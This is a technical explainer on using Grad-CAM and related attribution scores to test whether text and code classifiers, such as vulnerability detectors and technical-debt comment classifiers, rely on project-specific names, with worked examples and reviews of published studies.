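# Using Grad-CAM token scores to find codebase-specific reliance in text and code classifiers

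## What the method is meant to detect

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) estimates which parts of an input supported a neural network's decision. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the technique for image classifiers, where it produces a heatmap over the picture. The same calculation works on text and source code, where it gives each word or symbol a score. People often take a high score on a name that occurs in only one software project as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the classifier has learned patterns specific to the projects in its training data and will do worse on code from other projects. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how the classifier works, how its makers tested it and what the score measures.

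### From tokens to a prediction

Two invented inputs make the problem concrete. The first is a comment in a program, and a classifier must decide whether it reports a known bug:

```
// PlotGrid crashes on an empty list, fix later
```

The second is a C function, which a classifier must label "vulnerable" or "safe":

```c
char *qv_copy_name(const char *src) {
    char *buf = malloc(16);
    strcpy(buf, src);
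    return buf;
}
```

The right answer is "vulnerable" because the library function `strcpy` copies the whole source text, however long it is, and `buf` has room for only 16 bytes. Programmers made up the names `PlotGrid` and `qv_copy_name` for their own projects, whereas `crashes` and `strcpy` mean much the same thing everywhere.

Before either input reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word, symbol or piece of a word that the classifier receives as one unit. A common word such as `list` usually stays whole, while `PlotGrid` may become `Plot` and `Grid` because the tokenizer has no entry for the full name. The network replaces each token with its embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers adjusted during training. Hidden layers then transform these lists, mixing in information from other tokens, so that a later layer can respond to a combination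 such as a small `malloc` followed by `strcpy`. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a particular input.

The last layer turns the activations into one raw score per class, called a logit. A standard formula, softmax, then converts the logits into probabilities. For example, if "vulnerable" has a logit of 2 and "safe" has a logit of 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12%.

Training adjusts the network to make fewer errors on labelled examples, and any token that correlates with a label helps, whether or not it is proper evidence for that label. Suppose the training data hold 40 functions whose names begin with `qv_`, and 36 of them are vulnerable because that project's developers were careless for a year. The prefix is then an excellent predictor, and may even be better than `strcpy`, which careful programmers also use safely.

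### Names that predict the label by accident

Spurious reliance is dependence on a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not indicate it elsewhere. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) illustrates this with film reviews. Many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews, so a classifier learns to treat "Spielberg" as a positive word, though the name is not praise. In the paper's simple word-count model, the name of the action star Steven Seagal carried more weight than the word "failure".

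Wang and Culotta separate such words from genuine evidence by looking for a nearly identical sentence with a different word in the same place. A positive sentence about the direction of "spielberg" closely matches another positive sentence about the direction of "kevin", so the name seems to make no difference. In another pair, one sentence has "refreshing" where the other has "rare", and the two have opposite labels.

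A decision rule built on such a feature is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. Code offers many shortcuts. For example, the survey *Pitfalls in Language Models for Code Intelligence* (2023) lists reliance on specific function names among the spurious correlations in vulnerability detection.

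A codebase-specific token is one found in only one or a few software projects. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models*, use the term "project-specific", mainly for the variable and function names that developers define. In one of their examples, a function reserves memory with `malloc` and never releases it. They measured the weight the classifier gave each token with integrated gradients, a method that sums gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. By this measure, the classifier gave almost all its weight to developer-defined names and ignored `malloc`.

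The usual way of testing a classifier does little to reveal this. Researchers shuffle all their examples and set some aside, perhaps a fifth, as a test set. This random split can put examples from the same project in both the training and test sets. If both contain `qv_` functions, the model can use the prefix to classify correctly in the test, just as it did in training. A project-disjoint split puts all of a project's examples in one set or the other, so `qv_` no longer appears in the test set and the model must use other evidence.

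The difference can be large. In *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026), one detector's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.446 on a random split to 0.298 on a project-disjoint one. Codebase-specific reliance is only one possible cause of such a fall. Projects contain many near-copies of their own code, and a random split can raise the score by putting those copies in both the training and test data. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) describes a classifier that predicted which lines of code would be deleted implausibly well because its training and test data shared lines added by the same commits. The unseen projects may also contain different kinds of bug.

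A high score on a random split also doesn't prove that a model relied on names. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports that a simple classifier performed well at vulnerability detection when given only word counts, with no information about what the program does. Those counts include common words as well as private names. Finding out which tokens a model used requires looking at individual predictions.

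### Attribution scores and the 2016 method

An attribution score is a number that expresses how much a token contributed to one prediction. Methods usually divide the logit of a chosen class among the tokens, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). The logit is a cleaner target than the probability, which also changes whenever the other class's logit changes.

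Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors, called filters, across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that shows where its pattern occurs and how strongly. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the maps still preserve position but respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects.

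The first step asks how much each filter matters to the class. The gradient of the logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit would change if that activation rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all positions in a filter's map:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_k(p)}$$

Here $s$ is the logit of the chosen class, $A_k(p)$ is the activation of filter $k$ at position $p$ (a grid cell, given by its row and column), and $N$ is the number of positions. The result, $w_k$, is a single weight for the whole filter.

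The second step multiplies every map by its weight, adds the maps together position by position, and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$\text{score}(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w_k\, A_k(p)\right)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues added it to show only evidence in favour of the class, and they expected negative regions to belong to other objects in the picture. The output is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in two of the networks they used, which software enlarges to cover the image. For text, positions in a sequence replace rows and columns.

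A token gets a score of zero whether its total in the second step is negative or zero. Each score belongs to a position in a hidden layer, not to the token alone. Earlier layers have already mixed in information from neighbouring tokens, so a high score at `qv` may partly come from the words around it.

The 2016 paper also includes a model example of using Grad-CAM to find a shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. It did well on further images from the search engine but reached only 82% at test time. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then counted the men and women in the images and found the imbalance the heatmaps had suggested, with men in 78% of the doctor images and women in 93% of the nurse images. After they added female doctors and male nurses, while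 keeping the number of images per class the same, a retrained network scored 90% on what they describe as a more balanced test set. It is unclear from that description whether both scores come from the same test images, so the gain may not be exactly eight points.

### Four claims in one reading

Applied to code, the reasoning is that Grad-CAM gives `qv` a high score and `qv` belongs to one project, so the model has overfitted to that project. This argument requires four claims.

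1. The score reflects what moved the model's output.
2. The token is specific to the codebase.
3. The token is not a legitimate sign of the label.
4. The model will therefore do worse on other codebases.

Besides the heatmap, Selvaraju and colleagues had counted the images, knew that hair has no bearing on whether someone is a nurse, and retrained the network. A heatmap of a C function doesn't come with this additional evidence. Each claim can fail while the others hold, and the published experiments test different claims, mostly with attribution methods other than Grad-CAM, so their results may not apply to Grad-CAM. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

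Faithfulness is the degree to which attribution scores reflect what determined the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. The two are easy to confuse here, because a bright patch on `qv` looks very convincing to someone who already suspects overfitting.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that Grad-CAM's averaging step can make it highlight places the model did not use. For example, suppose a feature map has two positions, with activations 4 and 2, and the logit is −1 times the first plus 5 times the second. The first position lowers the logit by 4 and the second raises it by 10. Grad-CAM averages the gradients −1 and 5 to get a weight of 2 and multiplies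 each activation by it, so the position that lowered the logit scores 8 and the one that raised it scores only 4.

Draelos and Carin propose an alternative, HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient and would give −4 and 10. The two methods agree in networks that average each feature map just before a single final layer, because all positions in a map then share one gradient. Grad-CAM averages gradients for any type of input, so the objection also applies to token sequences when gradients differ between positions.

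Experiments on images support this concern. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image, and most methods in the Grad-CAM family still gave that part positive scores. Earlier, Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of images and measured how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between those changes and the Grad-CAM scores averaged 0.254, which is weak, though higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 for three older methods.

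Masking is one kind of perturbation test. These tests change, remove or insert tokens (or patches) and measure how the prediction changes. For the C function, the obvious test is to rename `qv_copy_name` to something neutral. The code inside the function still does the same thing, so any change in the logit comes from the name. Sarpong and Commey argue that gradient-based scores in general describe associations relative to some reference, and can be read as causal only under extra assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg would also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a method may be faithful enough for one model or task and not for another.

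**The token is specific to the codebase.** This is the easiest claim to check, by counting the projects that contain the token. But the classifier may receive a name in pieces. `PlotGrid` may occur in only one project, while `Plot` and `Grid` occur in thousands, so a high score on `Grid` is weak evidence of reliance on any one project. Rarity in the training data can also mislead, because a public library function may appear in only one training project but be common outside the training data.

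Tokens that aren't codebase-specific names can also be shortcuts. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes a vulnerability dataset in which 115 of 116 buffers of size 32 were in code labelled safe.

**The token is not a legitimate sign of the label.** In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) concludes that deciding which correlations are spurious takes knowledge of the domain. He uses a toy model of food reviews in which a number α, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly pizza is associated with praise. In the model's simplest form, a share (1 + α)/2 of pizza reviews are positive. If α is 0.5, that share is 75%, and "pizza" is a useful clue. Among reviewers who dislike pizza, α might be −0.5 and the share 25%, so treating "pizza" as a sign of praise would be misleading. In both groups, changing the dish in a review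 does not change its sentiment. The word "delicious" also predicts praise, but changing that word can change the sentiment. Correlations alone don't reveal this difference between the two words.

The decision can be hard in code. Suppose the `qv` project wraps `strcpy` in a function called `qv_fastcopy`, which never checks lengths. The name is specific to that codebase, but a call to the function is still good evidence of a vulnerability. The decision also depends on the tool's purpose. Arp and colleagues note that a spurious correlation in one setting may be a valid signal in another, and they advise researchers to define the objective beforehand. If the classifier will only run on `qv`, its users may want it to learn which of the project's modules are fragile.

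**The model will do worse on other codebases.** Even when the first three claims hold, the drop in performance may be small. A model can respond to both `qv` and `strcpy`, and on a new project `strcpy` may be enough for it to classify the code correctly. *LineVD* (2022), which describes a detector for vulnerable statements, suggests that variable and function names from the same project may help the model. Yet the detector scored only slightly lower on held-out projects than on random splits. *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022) found a wider gap across several detectors, averaging 0.11 in F1 and reaching 0.32 at most.

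How much performance a model loses also depends on how the new project uses the name. If `qv` never occurs there, the classifier has one fewer clue, but if the project uses `qv` for its most carefully reviewed code, the old association produces false alarms.

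## Grad-CAM on a convolutional text classifier

It is hard to check whether an attribution score reflects what affected a large network's output, but a small convolutional text classifier is simple enough to work through by hand. Its filters slide along a sentence instead of across an image. There are two ways to apply Grad-CAM to such a classifier, and they can give different results about which words mattered.

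### How the classifier gets its logit

Suppose a classifier predicts whether a code comment reports a known problem, and its input is `TODO fix ZkPeer timeout`. `ZkPeer` is an invented class name that occurs in one project, while the other three words are common. Each word counts as one token, which keeps the arithmetic short.

The classifier replaces each word with its embedding. A filter two words wide then reads the comment in overlapping pairs: "TODO fix", "fix ZkPeer" and "ZkPeer timeout". The filter is a list of numbers learned in training, half of them for the left word and half for the right. Its activation for pair $p$ is

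$$A_k(p) = \mathbf{f}_k^{\text{left}}\cdot\mathbf{x}_p + \mathbf{f}_k^{\text{right}}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{p+1}$$

where $\mathbf{x}_p$ is the embedding of word $p$, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. Real classifiers usually add a constant and replace negative results with zero. The better a pair matches what the filter learned to detect, the higher the activation.

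Max pooling keeps each filter's highest activation and discards the rest, so a comment of any length yields one number per filter. With two filters, the comment might produce these activations:

| | TODO fix | fix ZkPeer | ZkPeer timeout | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Filter 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A final layer combines the maxima into a logit. If it weights filter 1's maximum by 0.5 and filter 2's by 1.5 and adds the results, the logit is 0.45 + 1.2 = 1.65.

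The pair "fix ZkPeer" contributes nothing to that total, because both filters responded more strongly to another pair. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) makes the general point that word sequences that no filter picks do not influence the decision.

The sequences that filters do pick may not matter much either. Max pooling always passes on a value for each filter, even when nothing in the text matches the filter well. Jacovi and colleagues call these weak matches accidental. To measure how common they are, the researchers gave each filter in a film-review classifier a threshold, the lowest value above which at least 75% of the activations came from reviews that the model put in the filter's favoured class. They then set every pooled value below its threshold to zero. This removed about 44% of the values and made the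 classifier slightly more accurate. A rare name may therefore be picked only because nothing else in the text matched the filter better.

### Ordinary Grad-CAM and the pair that max pooling ignored

Ordinary one-dimensional Grad-CAM uses the same two formulas as the image version, with word pairs as the positions. It starts with the gradient of the logit with respect to each filter's activation at each pair. A small increase in filter 1's activation for "TODO fix" raises the logit by half as much, while small changes at the other two pairs have no effect because max pooling discards those values. Filter 1's gradients are therefore 0.5, 0 and 0, which average about 0.17. Filter 2's gradients are 0, 0 and 1.5, which average 0.5.

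Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by its filter's average and adds up the results for each pair:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{TODO fix:}\quad & \tfrac{0.5}{3}(0.9) + \tfrac{1.5}{3}(0) = 0.15\\
\text{fix ZkPeer:}\quad & \tfrac{0.5}{3}(0.1) + \tfrac{1.5}{3}(0.7) \approx 0.37\\
\text{ZkPeer timeout:}\quad & \tfrac{0.5}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1.5}{3}(0.8) = 0.40
\end{aligned}
$$

The middle pair gets more than twice the score of "TODO fix", although "TODO fix" added 0.45 to the logit and the middle pair added nothing. Filter 2's gradient is entirely at the last pair, but Grad-CAM averages it over all three pairs, so the middle pair's activation of 0.7 gives it a high score.

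Draelos and Carin raised this objection for images. Max pooling makes the problem severe because it leaves at most one non-zero gradient per filter. Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and gives the pairs scores of 0.45, 0 and 1.2, which add up to the logit.

Draelos and Carin measured the size of the discrepancy in two image networks that end in a single fully connected layer. For such networks, they can prove that HiResCAM shows exactly the locations the network used. The Grad-CAM maps differed from those locations for all 20 kinds of object they tested, by an average distance of 0.63 to 3.03. These distances don't measure how often a viewer would draw the wrong conclusion. The proof doesn't cover networks with several fully connected layers, and neither method is guaranteed to show the locations those networks used.

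Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a network closer to the text classifier, with one convolutional layer, max pooling over small blocks and a linear layer. They disconnected half of the pooled values from the output and gave the remaining weights random values. With more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image contains some activity, including in the disconnected half. In their larger, trained network, the strip of the image that could not affect the output accounted for about 22% of the Grad-CAM map's overall magnitude and none of the HiResCAM map's.

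The ignored pair can still matter when a word is replaced. If replacing "timeout" drops filter 2's activation for the last pair from 0.8 to 0, max pooling picks the 0.7 from "fix ZkPeer" instead, and the logit falls only from 1.65 to 1.50. Renaming `ZkPeer` changes both pairs, and if both activations dropped to 0, the logit would fall to 0.45. By this test, the project name matters far more than "timeout". Neither method's pair scores reveal this, because gradients describe the effect of slight changes and a rename is a large change.

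The three pair scores must then be converted into four word scores. One option is to add up the scores of the pairs that contain each word, which gives `ZkPeer` 0.77 and "timeout" 0.40. Averaging those scores instead gives 0.38 and 0.40, so "timeout" ranks highest. Words in the middle of a text belong to more pairs than words at the ends, so adding tends to give them higher scores. Some classifiers pad the ends of the text so that there is one position per token, which makes this choice unnecessary.

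### Grad-CAM-Text

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, avoid the averaging step. Their version, Grad-CAM-Text, begins with the pooled values. Each of these comes from one filter and one word sequence, and has one gradient. The effect of filter $k$ on class $j$ is

$$E_{j,k} = \left|\max\left(\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial v_k},\,0\right)\right| v_k$$

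where $s_j$ is the logit for the class and $v_k$ is the filter's maximum. A word's score is the sum of the effects of all filters whose picked sequence contains it:

$$E_{j,w} = \sum_{k\,:\,w \in N_k} E_{j,k}$$

Here $N_k$ is the sequence that filter $k$ picked. In the example, filter 1 has an effect of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and picked "TODO fix", while filter 2 has an effect of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 and picked "ZkPeer timeout". The word scores are:

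| Word | Grad-CAM-Text | Ordinary Grad-CAM, pairs added | Ordinary Grad-CAM, pairs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TODO | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| fix | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| ZkPeer | 1.20 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| timeout | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Grad-CAM-Text assigns no score to the pair "fix ZkPeer", so it avoids the objection to averaging. But it gives every word in a picked sequence the full effect of the filter, so the four scores add up to 3.3, twice the logit, and `ZkPeer` ties with "timeout". Someone looking for codebase-specific reliance would see a high score on the project name whether the filter had learned to detect that name, the word "timeout" or the combination.

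The method finally outputs non-overlapping sequences, ranked by the sum of their words' scores. When a classifier has filters of several widths, this ranking tends to favour long sequences because they have more words to add up. In one product review that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni print, all three top sequences are four tokens long, the widest their filters allow. When a listed sequence contains a project name, most of its score may therefore come from the name or from the other words.

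A filter's activation is a sum with one term for each word, so comparing the terms can break the tie. Jacovi and colleagues read off these terms separately. One filter in their classifier of electronics reviews gave "poorly designed junk" an activation of 7.31, of which "poorly" supplied 5.47, "designed" 0.97 and "junk" 0.87. *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses the same breakdown to divide a sequence's contribution to the class score among its words.

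Suppose that `ZkPeer` contributed 0.6 of filter 2's activation of 0.8 and "timeout" contributed 0.2. Cheng and colleagues' method would divide the 1.2 in the same proportion, giving `ZkPeer` 0.9 and "timeout" 0.3. If the contributions were swapped, the scores would be too. Grad-CAM-Text gives both words 1.2 in either case. The division is exact, but it requires filters that take word embeddings directly as input. In a network with several convolutional layers, the later filters take values that already mix neighbouring words.

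Even a correctly divided score may not show that the classifier relies on a particular name. Many word-level classifiers have a fixed vocabulary and give every word outside it the same embedding. If `ZkPeer` is outside the vocabulary, the classifier cannot tell it from any other unknown name, so a high score would mean that the classifier responds to unfamiliar names in general.

### What positive scores leave out

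Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM-Text both show only evidence for the chosen class. Ordinary Grad-CAM sums the filters and then discards negative totals, while Grad-CAM-Text removes each filter with a negative gradient before summing.

Adding a third filter to the example shows the difference. Its activation is 0.7 for "ZkPeer timeout" and 0 elsewhere, and the final layer multiplies its maximum by −2, so the logit falls by 1.4 to 0.25. Filters 2 and 3 together now contribute 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2 for "ZkPeer timeout", which counts slightly against the class. Grad-CAM-Text ignores filter 3 and still gives both words 1.2. Ordinary Grad-CAM gives the pair a negative total and changes it to zero, which leaves "fix ZkPeer" as the highest-scoring pair in the comment.

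Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni can also list evidence against a class by changing the max in the formula to min. Selvaraju and colleagues do something similar for images by reversing the sign of the gradients. In the example with three filters, "ZkPeer timeout" would top both lists. Similarly, in a real product review that the classifier called positive with a probability of only 0.514, "Hope this helps someone" is among Grad-CAM-Text's top five fragments both for and against the positive class. Anyone who saw only the first list would think the phrase was a sign of praise.

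For finding shortcuts, the omission of negative scores matters most when a rare name counts as evidence for the other class. In *Combining vagueness detection with deep learning to identify fake news*, Guélorget, Icard and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network to label articles "biased" or "legitimate". They used class activation mapping (CAM), which Grad-CAM generalises, and kept the negative scores. They mention that high-scoring tokens can help reveal whether a classifier has overfitted to a few words in its training articles.

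Some of the strongest scores in their results belong to names. "Carly" averaged −60.9 over 16 occurrences, the credit company "Experian" −48.6 over 40, and the software product "vSphere" −47.6 over 14. The negative scores mean that these tokens, with the words around them, pushed articles towards "legitimate". Their network averages each feature map just before its final layer, and Draelos and Carin proved that Grad-CAM and CAM produce identical explanations for such networks. Ordinary Grad-CAM for the "biased" class would therefore show zero wherever one of these names had a negative score. Running the method for the "legitimate" class as well could reveal the names.

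Guélorget and colleagues did not replace the names to see whether the predictions changed, so their results don't establish that the network had learned which names its legitimate sources tend to mention. The table was meant for adjectives and adverbs, and it includes these names only because the tagging software mislabelled them. Other names with equally strong scores may be missing from it.

### Whether people can tell a good model from a bad one

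Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested their method on people. They compared nine ways of choosing important fragments of a text. Two picked words or word sequences at random. A third, LIME, makes many altered copies of a text and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network to the words, and DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between that score and the score for a blank input. They tried each of these two with single words and with word sequences, which made four more methods. The last two were Grad-CAM-Text and decision trees trained to imitate the classifier's last layers.

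The classifiers had 50 filters each for widths of two, three and four words, and a hidden layer between max pooling and the output. Some labelled Amazon product reviews positive or negative, and the others sorted scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics. Each experiment used 100 texts per dataset, half of which the classifiers had got wrong. Three crowd workers answered each question about the reviews, and one student or graduate in a relevant subject answered each question about the abstracts. In all, 367 people took part for the reviews and 121 for the abstracts.

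In the experiment closest to detecting overfitting, participants judged which of two models was more reasonable. They saw a text, the class both models had predicted, and the top three fragments for each model. A confident choice of the better model scored 1 and a hesitant one 0.5. Wrong choices scored −1 or −0.5, and "no preference" scored 0.

For the reviews, the worse model trained for one pass through the data instead of eight, and its F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the better model. For the abstracts, the worse model trained on one narrow topic per class: computational linguistics for computer science, dynamical systems for mathematics and quantum physics for physics. Its F1 on the full range of topics was 0.85, compared with 0.94 for the better model. This resembles training a code classifier on too few projects, since the model can learn words that identify the narrow topic but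 are absent from other texts in the class.

Grad-CAM-Text did not help people find the worse model. It had the highest average for the reviews, but that was only 0.07 and not significantly different from the other methods, including the random ones. The workers also hardly agreed with one another, reaching about 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the abstracts, Grad-CAM-Text averaged −0.03. Only LRP and DeepLIFT with word sequences had some success there, averaging 0.24 and 0.22 when both models had classified the text correctly, compared with −0.04 for Grad-CAM-Text. When both models were wrong, no method scored above 0.03.

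| Method | Better model: reviews | Better model: abstracts | Guess the class: reviews | Guess the class: abstracts | Uncertain cases: reviews | Uncertain cases: abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random sequences | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
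| LRP, sequences | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, sequences | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

Selvaraju and colleagues had a better result with images. They asked 54 crowd workers to compare, on a scale from −2 to 2, two networks that had both recognised the object correctly. With Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a more detailed gradient map, the more accurate network got an average rating of 1.27, compared with 1.00 for the detailed map alone. The result for text may have been weaker partly because people can see at once whether a heatmap covers a dog, whereas three fragments from an abstract can look reasonable for either model. The two image networks also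 had different architectures, so their maps may have differed for reasons that had little to do with accuracy.

Factors other than the quality of the evidence also influenced participants. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that when two explanations were about equally good, people preferred the one with more fragments. Some participants marked a model down when a highlighted fragment awkwardly crossed a sentence boundary.

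Grad-CAM-Text scores may still contain traces of overfitting. The participants judged one text at a time and had no list of suspicious words, whereas a developer who knows the project's private names could add up the scores of those names over thousands of comments. The experiment does show that looking at a few highlighted fragments is a poor way to recognise a model whose training set was too narrow.

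Grad-CAM-Text did much better when people had to guess the model's prediction. Participants saw only the top three fragments from texts that the better model had classified with a probability above 0.9. Grad-CAM-Text averaged 0.65 for the reviews and 0.53 for the abstracts, behind LIME at 0.69 and 0.70. For misclassified reviews it scored 0.66, compared with 0.08 for LRP with sequences. So people can recognise a connection between the fragments and the predicted class.

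This is mixed evidence for using Grad-CAM to find shortcuts, because the experiment gives higher scores to explanations that make sense to people. A person can guess the class from "waste of money" but can't guess it from `ZkPeer` without knowing the codebase, so a method that correctly identified a model's reliance on that private name would score lower.

The remaining experiment used predictions with a probability below 0.7. Participants saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and the top three fragments for and against, and had to name the correct class without seeing the text. With Grad-CAM-Text, they averaged 0.51 on reviews the model had classified correctly and −0.42 on those it had misclassified, for an overall score of 0.05. Random words gave the same overall score. Participants seem to have mostly followed the model's prediction, whatever fragments they saw. LRP with sequences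 was the most consistent method, at 0.08 for the reviews and 0.17 for the abstracts.

### Applications to legal text and email

Other researchers have used ordinary Grad-CAM to inspect text classifiers but have tested the scores less. In *Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline*, Górski, Ramakrishna and Nowosielski (2020) applied it to a convolutional network that sorts sentences from US veterans' appeals by their role, such as evidence or reasoning. They wanted to learn how the choice of embeddings affects which words the network uses.

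In the heatmap comparisons, a word counted as highlighted if its score was at least 15% of the highest score in the sentence. On average, 47% to 67% of a sentence was highlighted, depending on the embeddings. The overlap between two networks on the same sentences was the number of words highlighted for both, divided by the number highlighted for either. It was 0.65 for one pair and 0.44 for another. A rare name might therefore be highlighted for one classifier but not for another trained on the same sentences. Some of the embeddings came from transformers, which adjust a word's embedding to its sentence, but the classifier that Grad-CAM explained was still convolutional.

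Górski and colleagues then made a list of the words that had scored highly in training and removed all other words from the test sentences. Accuracy stayed the same, at 0.70 with one set of embeddings and 0.85 with another. This is weaker support for the scores than it seems, because the list was long enough to leave the sentences coherent. In their example, only "unmistakable" was removed. They do not report results for a random list of the same length or for removing the high-scoring words instead.

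Chiper and Ionescu (2025), in *Every Character Counts*, use the same formulas in a phishing detector that processes emails one character at a time. They apply Grad-CAM to a convolutional network and to two recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one character to the next. The recurrent networks average their outputs over all positions before the classification layer, so Grad-CAM's averaging loses no information. However, the output at each character also depends on other characters, so a high score there may be largely due to text elsewhere in the email.

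The heatmaps for phishing emails highlighted web addresses, HTML tags and capitalised phrases such as "CLICK HERE". These look like sensible clues, but a classifier could also learn worse ones from this data. Chiper and Ionescu pooled eleven email collections, three of which contain only phishing, so any phrase found only in one of those three would perfectly predict phishing.

One of their examples is a legitimate email that the detector classified as phishing. The email contains a source code change, and the researchers attribute the error to the many symbols, capitalised terms and irregular patterns. The code also repeats `ctdb`, the name of a software project, dozens of times. The researchers do not report changing the symbols or the name to see whether the prediction changed, and the heatmap alone cannot show which of them the detector was responding to.

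## Classifiers of code comments that admit technical debt

Technical debt is the later work created by a quick solution in software. Developers often admit to it in comments, as in this one from the build tool Apache Ant: "Temporary—until we figure a better API". Researchers call such admissions self-admitted technical debt and build classifiers to find them so that teams can repair the code. The task is useful for studying codebase-specific reliance because the main dataset records which project each comment came from. Researchers can list the phrases a classifier seems to use and test it on a project left out of its training data.

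The dataset began as 259,229 comments from ten open-source Java projects. Everton Maldonado and Emad Shihab filtered out duplicates and comments that were unlikely to admit debt, then labelled the remaining 62,566 by hand. About 6.6% of those admit debt. An earlier method searched for 62 phrases, such as "hack", "ugly" and "give up", that researchers had noted while reading more than 100,000 comments. It was usually right when it found a phrase, but it missed most of the comments that admit debt.

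### Tracing a prediction back to phrases

*Neural Network-based Detection of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2019) trains a convolutional network on these comments. Like the small classifier in the previous section, the network has one layer of filters, max pooling and a final layer. It has 128 filters for each width from one to six words, or 768 in all.

To explain a prediction, Ren and colleagues take each filter's pooled value $x_i$ and calculate

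$$p_i = \frac{e^{w_i^{\text{debt}}x_i}}{e^{w_i^{\text{debt}}x_i}+e^{w_i^{\text{other}}x_i}}$$

where the two $w_i$ are the final layer's weights for that filter, one per class. If $p_i$ is above 0.5, they keep the word sequence that the filter picked. When several filters picked the same sequence, they average the probabilities. Finally, they merge overlapping sequences, so that "perhaps not" and "not really necessary" become the key phrase "perhaps not really necessary".

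In a comment that begins "todo temporary hack to avoid unnecessary bug reports", the word "todo" scored 0.98, "hack" 0.93 and "unnecessary bug" 0.58. The threshold is easy to pass because pooled values in this network are never negative, so $p_i$ exceeds 0.5 whenever a filter is active and has a larger weight for debt than for the other class. A weak, accidental match therefore counts as a key phrase.

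This method is closely related to Grad-CAM-Text, although it doesn't calculate gradients. The final layer is linear, so each weight is also the gradient of the logit with respect to the pooled value, and both methods start by multiplying that weight by the pooled value. Ordinary Grad-CAM would instead average each filter's gradient over all positions, including those that max pooling ignored.

Grad-CAM-Text sums the filters' contributions, while Ren and colleagues' formula averages their probabilities. In the earlier example, if the other class's weights are zero, their formula gives "TODO fix" 0.61 and "ZkPeer timeout" 0.77. Suppose that ten identical filters pick "TODO fix" instead of one. Together they add 4.5 to the logit, and Grad-CAM-Text raises the score of both words to 4.5. The averaged probability stays at 0.61, so "ZkPeer timeout" still ranks higher although it adds only 1.2. Under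 their formula, a project name that activates one filter can thus outrank a common word that supplies most of the evidence.

The one-word filters remove an ambiguity in Grad-CAM-Text. When such a filter selects a name, its score applies to that name and not to a neighbouring word.

### General phrases and local ones

Ren and colleagues trained the network on all ten projects and ranked the sequences by their total probability across the comments that admit debt. This produced 700 patterns, of which 377 occur in at least seven projects. "Todo" is among the top three patterns and "hack" among the top ten in every project. About 50 words occur in only one or two projects. One is "revisit", which ranks third for the modelling framework EMF. Only EMF's developers use it for debt in the dataset.

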